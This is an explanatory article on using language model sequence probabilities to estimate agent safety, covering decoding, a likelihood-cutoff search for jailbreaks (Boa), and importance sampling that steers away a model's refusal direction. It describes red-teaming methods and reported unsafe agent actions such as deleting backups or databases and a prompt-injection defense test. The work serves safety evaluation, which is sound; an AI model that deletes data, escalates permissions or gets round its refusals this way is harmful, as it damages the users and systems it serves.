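# Whether language model sequence probabilities measure how plausible an agent's behavior is

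## How a language model assigns a probability to an agent's behavior

A language model agent is a program built around a language model, a system that generates text one small piece at a time. The program gives the model a task, carries out any tool calls in the model's output (running a command, querying a database, sending an email), adds the results to the text, and has the model continue until the task ends. Generation usually involves random sampling, so the same agent can finish a task safely on one run and delete a production database on another. The model assigns a probability to each of those runs. Some methods for estimating an agent's safety use that probability to decide which possible behaviors are realistic enough to include in the estimate, and researchers disagree about whether it is suitable for this.

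### From tokens to sequences

A language model operates on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, usually of tens of thousands or more. Given the text so far, the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities by raising the number *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Every token therefore gets a probability above zero, and the probabilities add up to one.

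The probability of a longer text follows from the chain rule. If x is the prompt and y₁ to yₙ are the generated tokens, then

P(y₁, …, yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one token given everything before it, and the product of the factors is the sequence probability. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch et al., 2024), a survey of generation methods, points out that drawing tokens one at a time from these distributions is mathematically equivalent to drawing a whole sequence at once. The sequence probability is therefore how often the model will produce that sequence from the same prompt, as long as the sampling method doesn't alter the model's probabilities. An output with a probability of one in 100,000 will turn up about once in 100,000 attempts.

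Researchers usually work with the log-likelihood, the natural logarithm of the sequence probability, because it turns a product of many probabilities into a sum, which is easier to handle. Log-likelihood is measured in nats. A token with probability 0.9 contributes about −0.105 nats, and a token with probability 0.01 contributes about −4.6.

Sequence probability falls very quickly with length. If every token in an output has a probability of 0.9, the sequence probability is about 2.7 in 100,000 (−10.5 nats) after 100 tokens and about 10⁻⁴⁶ (−105 nats) after 1,000, even though no token was unlikely. A strange 20-token output whose tokens have a probability of only 0.5 each has a sequence probability of about one in a million, far higher than that of the routine 1,000-token output. Lin, Suri and colleagues (2026) therefore make their cutoff relative to length in *Toward a Principled Framework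 for Agent Safety Measurement*.

### How the decoder changes the probabilities

The decoder is the rule that chooses tokens using the model's token probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Temperature sampling divides every logit by a constant before the softmax. A temperature below 1 sharpens the distribution, a temperature above 1 flattens it, and a temperature of 1 leaves it unchanged. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Both set the probabilities of all other tokens to zero and rescale the rest to add up to one. *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) explains that truncation addresses the unreliable tail of the distribution, where very improbable tokens are occasionally sampled and make the text worse.

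An invented example shows the size of the effect. An agent is about to issue a file command, and the model spreads its probability over four tokens:

| Next token | Model's probability | With temperature 0.5 | With top-p of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| read | 0.60 | 0.828 | 0.632 |
| list | 0.25 | 0.144 | 0.263 |
| move | 0.10 | 0.023 | 0.105 |
| delete | 0.05 | 0.006 | 0 |

The model is the same in every column, but the chance of "delete" falls from one in 20 to about one in 174 to zero. Real settings often combine these rules. For example, Lin and colleagues ran Llama-3.1 models at a temperature of 0.6 with top-p of 0.9, and Qwen2.5 models at 0.7 with top-p of 0.8 and top-k of 20. A sequence probability describes a deployed agent only if the calculation includes the deployed decoder. Outside evaluators often cannot do this calculation because, as Welleck and colleagues note, companies that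 sell access to models increasingly withhold next-token probabilities. These evaluators can only estimate the probability of a behavior by sampling many outputs and counting how often it occurs.

### Agent trajectories

A trajectory is one complete run of an agent. It consists of the text and tool calls that the model generates and the environment's replies, such as file contents, error messages and search results. The usual practice is to score only the model's tokens. *Selective Rollout* (2026), a paper on training agents by reinforcement learning, writes the log-likelihood of a trajectory as a sum over the positions of those tokens and skips every observation from the environment.

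The replies still affect the score, because the probability of each later token depends on them. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains an agent to query databases, keeps the query results in the model's context but leaves the probabilities of those results out of the training objective. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning, gives a practical reason for this convention, warning that scoring the inserted tokens amounts to training a model to predict a search engine's output as if the model had chosen it.

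Under this convention, a safety estimate is conditional on how the environment responds. Lin and colleagues treat the replies as fixed once the model has made its tool calls, which is reasonable in a simulated test environment, but live environments vary. If an agent deletes files only after a "disk full" error, and does so one time in five, then an error that appears in one run in 1,000 leads to deleted files in one run in 5,000. The one-in-five rate comes from the model's probabilities, but the error rate has to come from another source.

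### Entropy, typical trajectories and the mode

Entropy is the average negative log-likelihood of the model's own samples, in total or per token, and it measures how widely the model spreads its probability. For example, a coin that lands heads 60% of the time has an entropy of about 0.97 bits per flip. The most probable sequence of 100 flips is all heads, but that sequence almost never occurs, so the most probable sequence is a poor guide to what will happen.

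If a coin lands heads 90 percent of the time, the single most probable sequence of 100 tosses, the mode, is 100 heads, because heads is more likely on every toss. Its probability is 0.9 multiplied by itself 100 times, the same 2.7 in 100,000 as for the 100 tokens above. Any particular sequence of 90 heads and 10 tails is about 3.5 billion times less probable, but there are about 17 trillion such sequences, and their combined probability is 13 percent. Someone who tosses the coin 100 times will see roughly 90 heads and will almost never see the mode. A sequence with 90 heads has a negative log-likelihood of 32.5 nats, which equals the entropy of 100 tosses, while the mode's is only 10.5. Welleck and colleagues point out that even if the coin lands heads only 51 percent of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads.

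A typical trajectory is one whose log-likelihood is close to the average for the model's own samples. Tokens, unlike coin tosses, are not independent, so applying this idea to language models requires a further argument. *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai, 2024) proves that, as a generated text gets longer, its negative log-likelihood per token approaches the average entropy of the distributions from which the model sampled each token. In the paper's experiments with GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, the models' own texts stayed within two standard deviations of that prediction.

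Mudireddy and colleagues also found texts that are too probable to be typical. Llama 3.1 8B gave each next token in an excerpt from *Alice in Wonderland*, which it had evidently memorized, a probability of about 99 percent on average. They still expect a random sample from the model to depart from the excerpt after about 100 tokens.

Their theorem compares each text with the entropy along its own path, which varies from text to text. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, stress that language model generation is neither stationary nor ergodic, meaning that its statistics shift as the text goes on and one long run need not resemble another. An agent that refuses a task in two lines and an agent that spends an hour investigating may both be behaving normally, even though their log-likelihoods differ by hundreds of nats. An average over all runs can therefore be a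 misleading reference point for either.

Yang and colleagues also convert entropy into a branching factor, *e* raised to the entropy per token, which they interpret as the effective number of plausible next steps. For the 90 percent coin, it is about 1.4. In their tests, training a model to follow instructions and human preferences cut the branching factor two- to fivefold overall, and in some cases from 12 to 1.2 at the start of an output. Such models leave the decoder fewer alternatives to prune, which helps explain why the choice of decoder often affects them less.

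### Calibration

Calibration is agreement between a model's probabilities and the frequencies of whatever someone uses them to predict, so a complete definition must specify what they predict. For answers to questions, *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) gives the standard definition, that an answer given with confidence p should be correct with a probability of about p. For text, *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) uses a different definition, under which a model is calibrated if the entropy of its generations equals its log loss on human text, which is the average negative log-likelihood it assigns to that text.

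Even if a model failed both tests, its sequence probabilities would still match how often it produces each sequence, because it generates sequences by sampling from those probabilities. Calibration matters when the probabilities are used to estimate something outside the model, such as human behavior or events in the world.

### What "plausible" can mean

Much of the dispute over sequence probabilities is about what "plausible" means. It can mean how often this deployed agent would do something, in which case the relevant quantity is the behavior frequency. A behavior is a set of trajectories in which the agent does the same relevant thing, such as deleting a database, however they are worded. Its frequency is the sum of their probabilities in a given context and under a given decoder. Wagner and Abend describe the same kind of sum for simple answers. A model that predicts a coin toss may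 divide its probability between "heads" and "the coin landed on heads", so the probability of the answer is the sum of the two. They add that sorting responses by answer is not always easy, since it is unclear where "probably heads" belongs. With agents, a judge does this sorting. The judge is the person, program or model that labels each trajectory safe or unsafe.

"Plausible" can also mean that a behavior looks realistic to an informed person, such as a systems administrator reading the log, or that it matches what people or other agents do in the same position. A behavior's plausibility in either sense can easily differ from how often a particular agent does it. Suppose an agent told to free up disk space deletes the only backup. An administrator might find this entirely believable, and people have certainly done it, but this agent might do it once in 50,000 runs. Another agent might retry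 the same failing command 40 times in a row on every second run, which looks nothing like what a person would do.

Wagner and Abend explain why one set of token probabilities is unlikely to serve all these purposes. They consider a coin that favors heads, say at 60 percent. A model that imitates written text will reproduce whatever skew writers have when they mention coin tosses. A model meant to predict correctly as often as possible should say "heads" every time. A model meant to report the chances should put 60 percent on heads. Pretraining, the first stage of a language model's training, fits the model to text. Later stages reward good responses, which shifts probability toward the best one. An agent's probability of erasing a backup therefore partly reflects what its developers rewarded, and need not resemble the rate at which human administrators erase backups.

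### Why a safety estimate needs a rule about what counts

The softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so an agent that samples at a temperature of 1 without truncation could produce almost any text. Practically every such agent could delete a database if it had the necessary access, so asking whether it *could* doesn't help compare agents. Truncation removes some sequences but leaves far too many. With just two permitted tokens at each of 1,000 steps, there are about 10³⁰¹ possible sequences.

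A handful of test runs can miss an agent's rare behaviors. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to several chat models. With greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of them. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request at a temperature of 1, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent. Rare outputs matter at scale because a model that receives a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, will produce one such answer a day on average. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) reports that many queries have a small but nonzero probability of eliciting a given behavior, and that much of the risk in deployment often comes from the queries with the largest probabilities.

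An estimate therefore needs a rule for which possible behaviors to count and how much weight to give each. Lin and colleagues count only the trajectories whose sequence probability is above a cutoff. Angell and colleagues measure the total frequency of a behavior, counting every output that shows it, however improbable. A third, looser group of proposals either corrects the raw likelihood, for example by averaging it per token, or replaces it with another measure of plausibility.

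## The case for a likelihood cutoff

Safety benchmarks usually run an agent once per task with greedy decoding, or take a handful of random samples, and report the share of runs that a judge labels unsafe. Shuyi Lin, Anshuman Suri, Alina Oprea and Cheng Tan argue that this shows only what the agent happened to do, while a developer deciding whether to deploy it needs to know what it could do. They therefore want evaluators to search systematically through every trajectory that is likely enough to matter, as defined by a likelihood cutoff.

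### Why search instead of sampling

They argue that an agent may behave differently in deployment than it did in testing. Deployed agents seldom use greedy decoding, so a prompt that led to a harmless trajectory today may lead to a different one tomorrow. Safety training makes unsafe behavior less probable without necessarily removing it, so a few test runs will rarely include the unsafe trajectories that remain. Agents can also do things that nobody can undo, such as deleting a database or completing a money transfer.

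The arithmetic of sampling supports a likelihood cutoff. If an agent does something once in 10,000 runs, ten runs have a 99.9 percent chance of missing it, and an evaluator needs about 30,000 runs per prompt for a 95 percent chance of seeing it even once. Behavior this rare still matters if more than a billion people run agents continuously, as *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) envisages. In *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing*, Lin, Suri and colleagues give the example of a string of refusals followed by an unsafe answer at sample 1,431, and argue that no finite number of samples can reveal how many more unsafe answers exist. They are right, though sampling can still put an upper limit on how often unsafe answers occur.

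Sampling also wastes computation by drawing the most probable outputs again and again, whereas a search can visit each branch once and then move on to others. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) provides independent evidence for this advantage. It compares a search that always extends the most probable unfinished response with a sampling method given the same computing budget. In a test on toxic text, the search certified 7.6 times as many prompts as risky, meaning that the model had more than a 10 percent chance of giving a toxic response, and used less than a quarter as many model calls. However, the responses were at most 32 tokens long, much shorter than a typical agent trajectory.

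A search without a cutoff would be of little use, because almost any unsafe text has some probability above zero. Engineers who test aircraft and cars in simulation face a similar problem. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three tasks: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. Searching for the most likely failure steers engineers away from far-fetched scenarios, much as a cutoff does. In that field, though, the probabilities usually describe disturbances in the environment, such as the behavior of other drivers, and the system under test stays fixed. Lin and colleagues instead take the probabilities from the agent and treat the environment's replies as fixed.

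### The jailbreak oracle problem

Lin, Suri and colleagues (2025) first developed the idea for single responses from chat models in *LLM Jailbreak Oracle*. They define a jailbreak as a response that complies with a harmful request. The jailbreak oracle problem is to determine, given a model, a prompt, a decoder, a judge and a likelihood threshold, whether there is any response that the judge labels a jailbreak and whose sequence probability is at least the threshold. A procedure that solves this problem, called an oracle, returns either "Sat" (satisfiable) with the unsafe response, or "Unsat" with evidence that it has explored the alternatives sufficiently.

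The problem is trivial with greedy decoding, which gives only one response to check. Top-k and top-p sampling can produce far too many responses to check one by one.

### Why the cutoff depends on length

The simplest threshold, a fixed probability such as one in 10 billion, would exclude most long trajectories, including ordinary ones, because sequence probability falls quickly with length. A threshold low enough to admit those trajectories would also admit very strange short responses.

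Lin and colleagues compare each response with what is normal for its length. Their reference point is Lₙ, the expected probability of the first n generated tokens:

Lₙ = E[P(y₁, …, yₙ | x)]

Here x is the prompt, y₁ to yₙ are the first n tokens that the model generates, and E is the average over outputs of at least n tokens drawn with the deployed decoder. To estimate Lₙ, an evaluator can sample many outputs, calculate the probability of the first n tokens of each, and take the mean. The cutoff for an output of n tokens is then

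τ(n) = ε × Lₙ

where ε (epsilon) is a number between 0 and 1 that the evaluator chooses. With an ε of one in 10,000, an output counts if it is at least one ten-thousandth as probable as the average for its length.

The agent version, published in May 2026, applies the same cutoff to whole trajectories and counts only the model's own tokens toward both length and probability. The trajectories that meet the cutoff form the in-budget set. Lin and colleagues then define a safety score:

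S = (total probability of the safe in-budget trajectories) / (total probability of all in-budget trajectories)

A score of 1 means that every in-budget trajectory is safe, and a score of 0 means that every one is unsafe. Suppose an agent has the task of freeing up disk space and can do only four things, each of which takes 50 tokens:

| Trajectory | Probability | Judge's label |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes temporary files | 0.70 | Safe |
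| Compresses old logs | 0.25 | Safe |
| Deletes the backups | 0.04999 | Unsafe |
| Erases a database | 0.00001 | Unsafe |

Each trajectory is sampled with its own probability, so L₅₀ is the sum of the squared probabilities, about 0.555. With an ε of one in 10,000, the cutoff is about 0.000056, and only the first three trajectories are above it. The safety score is 0.95 divided by 0.99999, or about 0.95. An oracle would return "Sat" and the trajectory that deletes the backups. If the evaluator lowered ε to one in 100,000, the fourth trajectory, which erases the database, would count too.

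In the oracle study, Lin and colleagues departed from the definition of Lₙ by estimating it from responses to harmless prompts instead of the prompt under test. Their cutoff therefore compares a jailbreak with an ordinary helpful answer. Refusals tend to be short and formulaic, so estimating Lₙ from the harmful prompt itself would probably give a higher value and a stricter cutoff. They also say that an ε of one in 10,000 corresponds to jailbreaks that may appear once in 10,000 generations, but ε is a ratio of two likelihoods, not a frequency.

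### How the search works

Lin and colleagues call their search system Boa. For a single response, it first draws ten ordinary samples to catch the easy cases. If none is unsafe, it builds a tree in which each branch is a possible next token, and it drops any branch whose likelihood falls below the cutoff. Boa generates several continuations of a branch, has a language model judge score how fully they carry out the harmful request, and explores the highest-scoring branches first. Processing outputs in batches, reusing earlier judgments and filtering out obvious refusals raised the average number of sequences Boa could judge per prompt from about 990 to 9,700.

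Agents produce much more text. One turn can run to hundreds of tokens, so a search that called the judge after every token would run out of time before the agent used a single tool. The agent version of Boa therefore extends each branch four tokens at a time, with up to ten alternatives at each point. It explores widely near the start of a turn and later concentrates on branches that look likely to end badly. When a branch contains a valid tool call, the environment runs it, and a new tree starts from the result. The trees for successive turns form a larger tree, which Boa explores one level at a time.

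The judge labels each finished trajectory. If a branch runs out of budget before finishing, Boa samples several random completions and averages the judge's scores for them. It then works back from the ends of the branches to the start, combining their scores weighted by probability. Trajectories with malformed tool calls count as safe, because the calls never reach the environment.

### Results for single responses

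In the oracle study, Lin and colleagues tested eight open-weight models on 128 harmful requests. They set ε to one in 10,000 and used each model's default decoder, with a limit of 600 seconds per prompt. For comparison, they tried plain sampling, which could process as many tokens as Boa, and beam search, which keeps only the most probable partial responses at each step. The table gives the percentage of prompts for which each method found an unsafe response.

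| Model | Plain sampling | Beam search | Boa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 91.4 | 84.4 | 95.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 3.9 | 3.1 | 7.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7 | 14.1 | 24.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10.9 | 9.4 | 13.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 32.0 | 32.8 | 34.4 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 14.1 | 14.8 | 21.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 14.1 | 11.7 | 16.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 4.7 | 3.1 | 7.8 |

On every model, Boa found unsafe responses to more prompts than the other methods did. It found them for 31 prompts on Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 15 for plain sampling, and for 27 on Qwen 3 8B, compared with 18. On each of the other six models, Boa led by only three to five prompts, and some of those differences could be luck, since both methods involve chance. The results also depend on ε and the decoder.

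The case against greedy decoding is stronger. Lin and colleagues took prompts that automated attack methods had written for two of the models and tested each one with both greedy decoding and Boa. On Qwen 3, greedy decoding gave an unsafe response to 13.3 percent of the prompts, while Boa found one for 46.9 percent. On Llama 3.1, the figures were 25.0 and 39.1 percent. An evaluator who relied on greedy decoding would have counted many of these attacks as failures. Boa found far less in a model that had undergone latent adversarial training, a defense that disturbs a model's internal activations during training to make its refusals harder to bypass. It found no jailbreaks with that model's default decoder, and with top-k sampling it found them for only 2.3 percent of the prompts.

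### Results for agents

The agent study drew its test cases from an existing benchmark, *Agent-SafetyBench* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2024). Zhang, Cui and colleagues wrote or adapted its 2,000 cases, which are set in 349 simulated environments and cover eight kinds of risk, from data leaks to physical harm. They also trained a judge model that labeled 91.5 percent of 200 test records correctly, compared with 75.5 percent for GPT-4o.

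Lin and colleagues ran four models on the benchmark with greedy decoding, grouped the cases by whether all, some or none of the models were safe, and chose cases from each group. They report a final set of 72 prompts, but the selection they describe, six prompts for each of eight risk categories, would give 48.

Qwen2.5 32B had the highest mean safety score, at 0.53, followed by Llama 3.1 70B at 0.52. These averages depend on the mix of prompts, so they don't mean that either agent behaves unsafely half the time in ordinary use. The scores for each group of prompts are more informative. On the prompts where all four models were safe under greedy decoding, Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.88, so unsafe behavior that didn't appear under greedy decoding lowered its score by about an eighth on average. On the mixed prompts, Qwen2.5 32B scored 0.55 and Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.18.

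A score between 0 and 1 can also measure how much a defense helps. Lin and colleagues tried two defenses on seven cases of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Telling the agent not to trust instructions in such material raised the score of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.40 to 0.83. A more general safety reminder lowered it to 0.33, though it helped the other three models.

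The searches were fairly cheap:

| Model | Tokens generated per prompt | Seconds per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92,900 | 358 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 6,700 | 122 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 12,800 | 139 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1,100 | 190 |

Lin and colleagues say that most of the models used only as many tokens as 10 to 20 ordinary samples would. They attribute the much higher figure for Llama 3.1 8B to frequent invalid tool calls and retries. Invalid calls count as safe, so they probably raised the model's score, but it still came last.

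The low token counts also make it unclear how much of the tree Boa explored. Boa generated five continuations of 100 tokens to score each point in the tree. If the table includes those tokens, the average search on Llama 3.1 70B had enough to score only about two points. The study compares Boa with a single greedy run, so it doesn't show whether 20 ordinary samples would have revealed the same problems.

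The scores are also hard to interpret because the paper gives no value of ε for the agent runs and describes the safety score in two ways. It defines the score as a share of probability, but when reporting the experiments it describes it as the fraction of explored trajectories that the judge labels safe. The two could differ considerably. Boa's search favors unsafe branches, so an unweighted count would make an agent look more dangerous than it is.

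### What a search can prove

If Boa finds an unsafe response, the model can produce that response with the prompt and decoder used. The response's probability is also a minimum for how often the model behaves unsafely in that situation. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) extends this to several responses by adding up the probabilities of all the different harmful outputs that a search finds. The true probability of harm is at least that total. In the paper's experiments, the nonzero minimums ranged from about one in a million down to 10⁻³⁴. An event with a probability of 10⁻³⁴ will never happen in practice, which is a good reason to have some cutoff. For a long trajectory, however, even an in-budget example may guarantee only a tiny frequency of unsafe behavior, because τ(n) shrinks as n grows.

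Any such proof depends on the judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared safety judges with human labels on 6,442 samples and found that, in tests involving attacks, the judges did only slightly better than chance on average. Methods that make many attempts are especially vulnerable because the judge could mislabel a safe response on each one. A judge that wrongly flagged one safe response in 1,000 would raise about ten false alarms in the 9,700 sequences that Boa can judge for a single prompt.

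The oracle study doesn't establish how often this happened. In a development test on Llama 2, the share of prompts with an apparent jailbreak ranged from 35 percent with a simple word filter to 70 percent with the judge that Lin and colleagues chose. They chose it because it gave the highest rate, but both false alarms and real jailbreaks can raise the rate. Boa does return the response itself, so a person can check whether the jailbreak is real.

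If a search covers every response above the cutoff and finds nothing unsafe, then none of those responses is unsafe according to the judge. Responses below the cutoff remain unexamined, and their combined probability can be substantial. Wadhwa and colleagues tracked this remainder in a toxicity test with a fixed cutoff of one in 1,000. The search on Qwen3-4B reached the cutoff for 295 of 300 prompts. On average, it confirmed 68 percent of the probability as nontoxic and 9 percent as toxic, leaving 22 percent unresolved. The true average chance of a toxic response could therefore have been anywhere from 9 to 32 percent.

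The agent version of Boa provides a weaker guarantee even above the cutoff. It samples at most ten chunks at each point, but with only two permitted tokens at each step, there are 16 possible four-token chunks. It also carries only a sample of trajectories from one turn to the next. The search can therefore run out of branches before covering the whole in-budget set.

If the search runs out of time, it doesn't settle whether the model is safe. Lin and colleagues accept this and describe Boa as a "falsification tool rather than a formal verifier", meaning that it can show a model to be unsafe but usually cannot show it to be safe. In the oracle study, the search timed out on 70 percent of prompts for Llama 3.1 8B and 41 percent for Llama 3.1 70B. The smaller model had more candidate tokens at each step (2.33 on average, against 1.77) and wrote longer refusals (about 23 tokens, against 12).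 Those averages imply roughly 280 million possible paths through a refusal for the smaller model and fewer than 1,000 for the larger one.

Converting the percentages into prompts shows how much remained unknown:

| Outcome | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Found an unsafe response | 31 | 17 |
| Finished without finding one | 8 | 58 |
| Ran out of time | 89 | 53 |

Even if the judge made no mistakes, the share of prompts with an unsafe response above the cutoff could be anywhere from 24 to 94 percent for the smaller model and 13 to 55 percent for the larger one. These ranges overlap, so the discovery rates alone cannot establish which model has fewer such prompts.

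## The case for measuring the total frequency of a behavior

A developer who lets an agent manage databases may want to know how many it is likely to delete in a year. A likelihood cutoff cannot provide that number, because it only determines which individual trajectories to include. On a second view, a safety estimate should report the behavior frequency, in which every possible deletion counts in proportion to its probability, however small.

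Suppose that h(y) equals 1 if the judge labels trajectory y as showing the behavior and 0 if not. The frequency is then

F = Σ P(y | x) h(y)

where the sum runs over every trajectory that can follow the prompt x, and P is the probability under the deployed decoder. An agent might word and carry out a deletion in a million ways, each with a probability of one in a billion. It would then delete a database in one run in 1,000, even though the same trajectory would almost never appear twice.

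*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* argues for measuring total frequency because developers need numbers to decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable, what to fix before release and where to assign human overseers. Multiplying the frequency by the number of runs gives the expected number of incidents, which a developer can later compare with the number users report. The frequency doesn't reflect severity, so someone still has to weigh a one-in-a-million deletion against a one-in-a-hundred rude reply.

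However, frequencies are hard to measure. Angell and colleagues point out that *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* used the probability of a single handwritten answer as a proxy for the frequency of harmful answers, because estimating that frequency by sampling would have taken too much compute.

### Plain sampling

The simplest way to estimate F is to run the agent many times and report the share of runs that show the behavior. The relative standard error is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of cases found, so 100 cases give an error of about 10 percent. For a behavior that occurs once in a billion runs, that precision takes about 100 billion runs.

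If none of the n runs shows the behavior, the evaluator can still set an upper bound on its frequency, F. The chance of seeing no cases is (1 − F)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when F is about 3/n. After 300 clean runs, an evaluator can say with 95 percent confidence that the frequency is below about 1 percent. Showing that it is below one in a million takes three million clean runs. The bound is the same for short answers and very long trajectories, although long runs take more compute. Outside evaluators can calculate it without token probabilities, because it requires only the outputs and the judge's labels.

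Angell and colleagues ran the repeated-sampling experiment on four models besides Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives the percentage of the 313 harmful requests that each model answered harmfully at least once.

| Model | Greedy decoding | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6 | 99.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6 | 63.9 |
| Phi-4 | 1.0 | 27.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3 | 17.9 |

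Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B looked equally safe under greedy decoding but ended up ten percentage points apart. These percentages still don't measure how often each model gives harmful answers, because a request counts the same whether 1 or 5,000 of its 10,000 answers are harmful.

Even if a judge wrongly flagged only one safe answer in 10,000, a perfectly safe model would appear to give a harmful answer to 63 percent of the requests. The figure for Olmo-3-7B is much lower, which suggests that the judge actually used rarely makes such mistakes, at least with that model's answers.

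The experiment took more than three million answers per model. That is feasible for short chat replies but would be very expensive for agents that work for an hour at a time.

### How importance sampling works

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by drawing them from a proposal model, a second model that shows the behavior more often, and then correcting for the difference. The correction starts from the definition of F, with the prompt left out for brevity. Multiplying and dividing each term by Q(y), the proposal's probability for the trajectory, gives

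F = Σ Q(y) × [P(y) / Q(y)] × h(y)

The ratio P(y)/Q(y) is the importance weight, w(y). The right-hand side is the average value of w(y)h(y) over trajectories drawn from the proposal, so an evaluator can draw k trajectories and calculate

Estimate of F = (1/k) × Σ w(yᵢ) h(yᵢ)

If the proposal produces a certain deletion 1,000 times as often as the original model does, each occurrence counts as one thousandth of a case. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions equals F.

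The method works only if the proposal can produce every trajectory showing the behavior that the original model can. If the proposal never deletes files by overwriting them, the estimate omits those deletions, and more samples won't help. Evaluators therefore have to be careful when applying top-k or top-p sampling to the proposal, because it can remove a token that the original model's decoder keeps.

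An ideal proposal would show the behavior on every run and would keep the original model's mix of ways of doing it:

Q*(y) = P(y) h(y) / F

With this proposal, every importance weight would equal F, so a single sample would give the exact answer. Nobody can build it directly, because its formula contains F, which is unknown. But it shows that a good proposal should make the behavior common and raise the probability of all its forms by about the same factor.

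An invented example shows what happens when the factors differ. An agent deletes the backups once in 10,000 runs, usually by removing a directory and sometimes by overwriting the files. Two proposals both raise the total frequency to 50 percent:

| | Original model | Balanced proposal | Lopsided proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of removing the directory | 0.00008 | 0.40 | 0.001 |
| Probability of overwriting the files | 0.00002 | 0.10 | 0.499 |
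| Weight for removing the directory | 1 | 0.0002 | 0.08 |
| Weight for overwriting the files | 1 | 0.0002 | 0.00004 |
| Samples for a 10 percent standard error | 1,000,000 | 100 | 64,000 |

With the balanced proposal, about half of 100 samples contain a deletion, each with a weight of 0.0002, so the estimate is close to the true value of 0.0001. With the lopsided proposal, there is a 90 percent chance that none of the 100 samples removes the directory. The evaluator then sees about 50 deletions with identical weights and reports a frequency of 0.00002, a fifth of the true value. If one sample does remove the directory, the estimate jumps to about eight times the true value.

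*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* separates these two sources of error in a formula for the estimate's variance:

Variance = (F²/k) × [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r]

Here r is how often the behavior occurs under the proposal, and χ² (chi-square) measures how much the proposal's mix of trajectories showing the behavior differs from the original model's. The first term is large if the behavior is still rare under the proposal, and the second is large if the weights are uneven. In the example, χ² is zero for the balanced proposal and about 319 for the lopsided one.

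### Building a proposal

Angell and colleagues make their proposals by activation steering, which changes a model's internal activations as it generates text. For harmful requests, the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts gives a direction associated with refusing, which they partly remove from the activations. Stronger steering makes harmful answers more common, but it also moves the proposal further from the original model and makes the importance weights less even.

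They use two adjustments to limit this. The first is to mix the steered model's probabilities with the original model's at every token:

Q(token) = (1 − α) × steered probability + α × original probability

Any α above zero ensures that the proposal can produce everything the original model can, but the weights can still become very large in long sequences. With an α of 0.5, each token can at most double the weight, so 100 tokens could multiply it by up to 2¹⁰⁰. The second adjustment is to let the steered model write only the first few tokens and have the original model write the rest.

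Angell and colleagues use the cross-entropy method to choose the steering strength, the mixing share and the switching point. They draw answers from various candidate proposals, keep the harmful ones, and give each an importance weight reflecting how often the original model would produce it. They then select the settings that make this weighted collection most probable. They tune the proposal on 10 percent of the requests and use it for all of them.

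With 1,000 samples per request, importance sampling estimates generally agreed with estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples. Angell and colleagues report that importance sampling needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples overall and that 500 are enough for frequencies of around one in 10,000. They also tested questions that might lead Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to flatter the user or make up facts. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was greatest for the rarest behavior.

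These checks cover only frequencies that 10,000 ordinary samples can measure. Even with ten harmful answers in 10,000, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.0005 to 0.0018. The comparison also excludes requests for which brute force found no harmful answers. Yet Angell and colleagues report an estimate of 5 × 10⁻¹² for one request to Phi-4, and their brute-force test couldn't detect an error of a factor of a million in that estimate.

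Their tuning method also needs some harmful answers to start from, which may be hard to find when the behavior is very rare. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* instead trains the proposal by adjusting the original model's weights. Its training objective rewards a surrogate, a score that rises as the behavior becomes more likely, and penalizes departures from the original model's token probabilities. For example, if the behavior is an agent gaining extra permissions and then issuing a destructive delete command, the surrogate could simply reward delete commands. The surrogate may also reward harmless cases, since the judge later discards them, but it must not leave out important forms of the behavior.

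The paper tests this method on more than 300 events, most of which consist of a chosen word or token appearing in the output. These events have little to do with safety, but they are useful tests because the model's next-token probabilities show how close each ordinary run came to producing the token. The researchers could therefore calculate accurate reference values down to one in a billion. For events with probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, including the compute used for training. On GPT-2 Small, 128 samples usually gave an estimate within a factor of about 16 of the true value for events rarer than 10⁻⁷. That is rough, but plain sampling would almost always have returned zero. The outputs were at most 50 tokens long.

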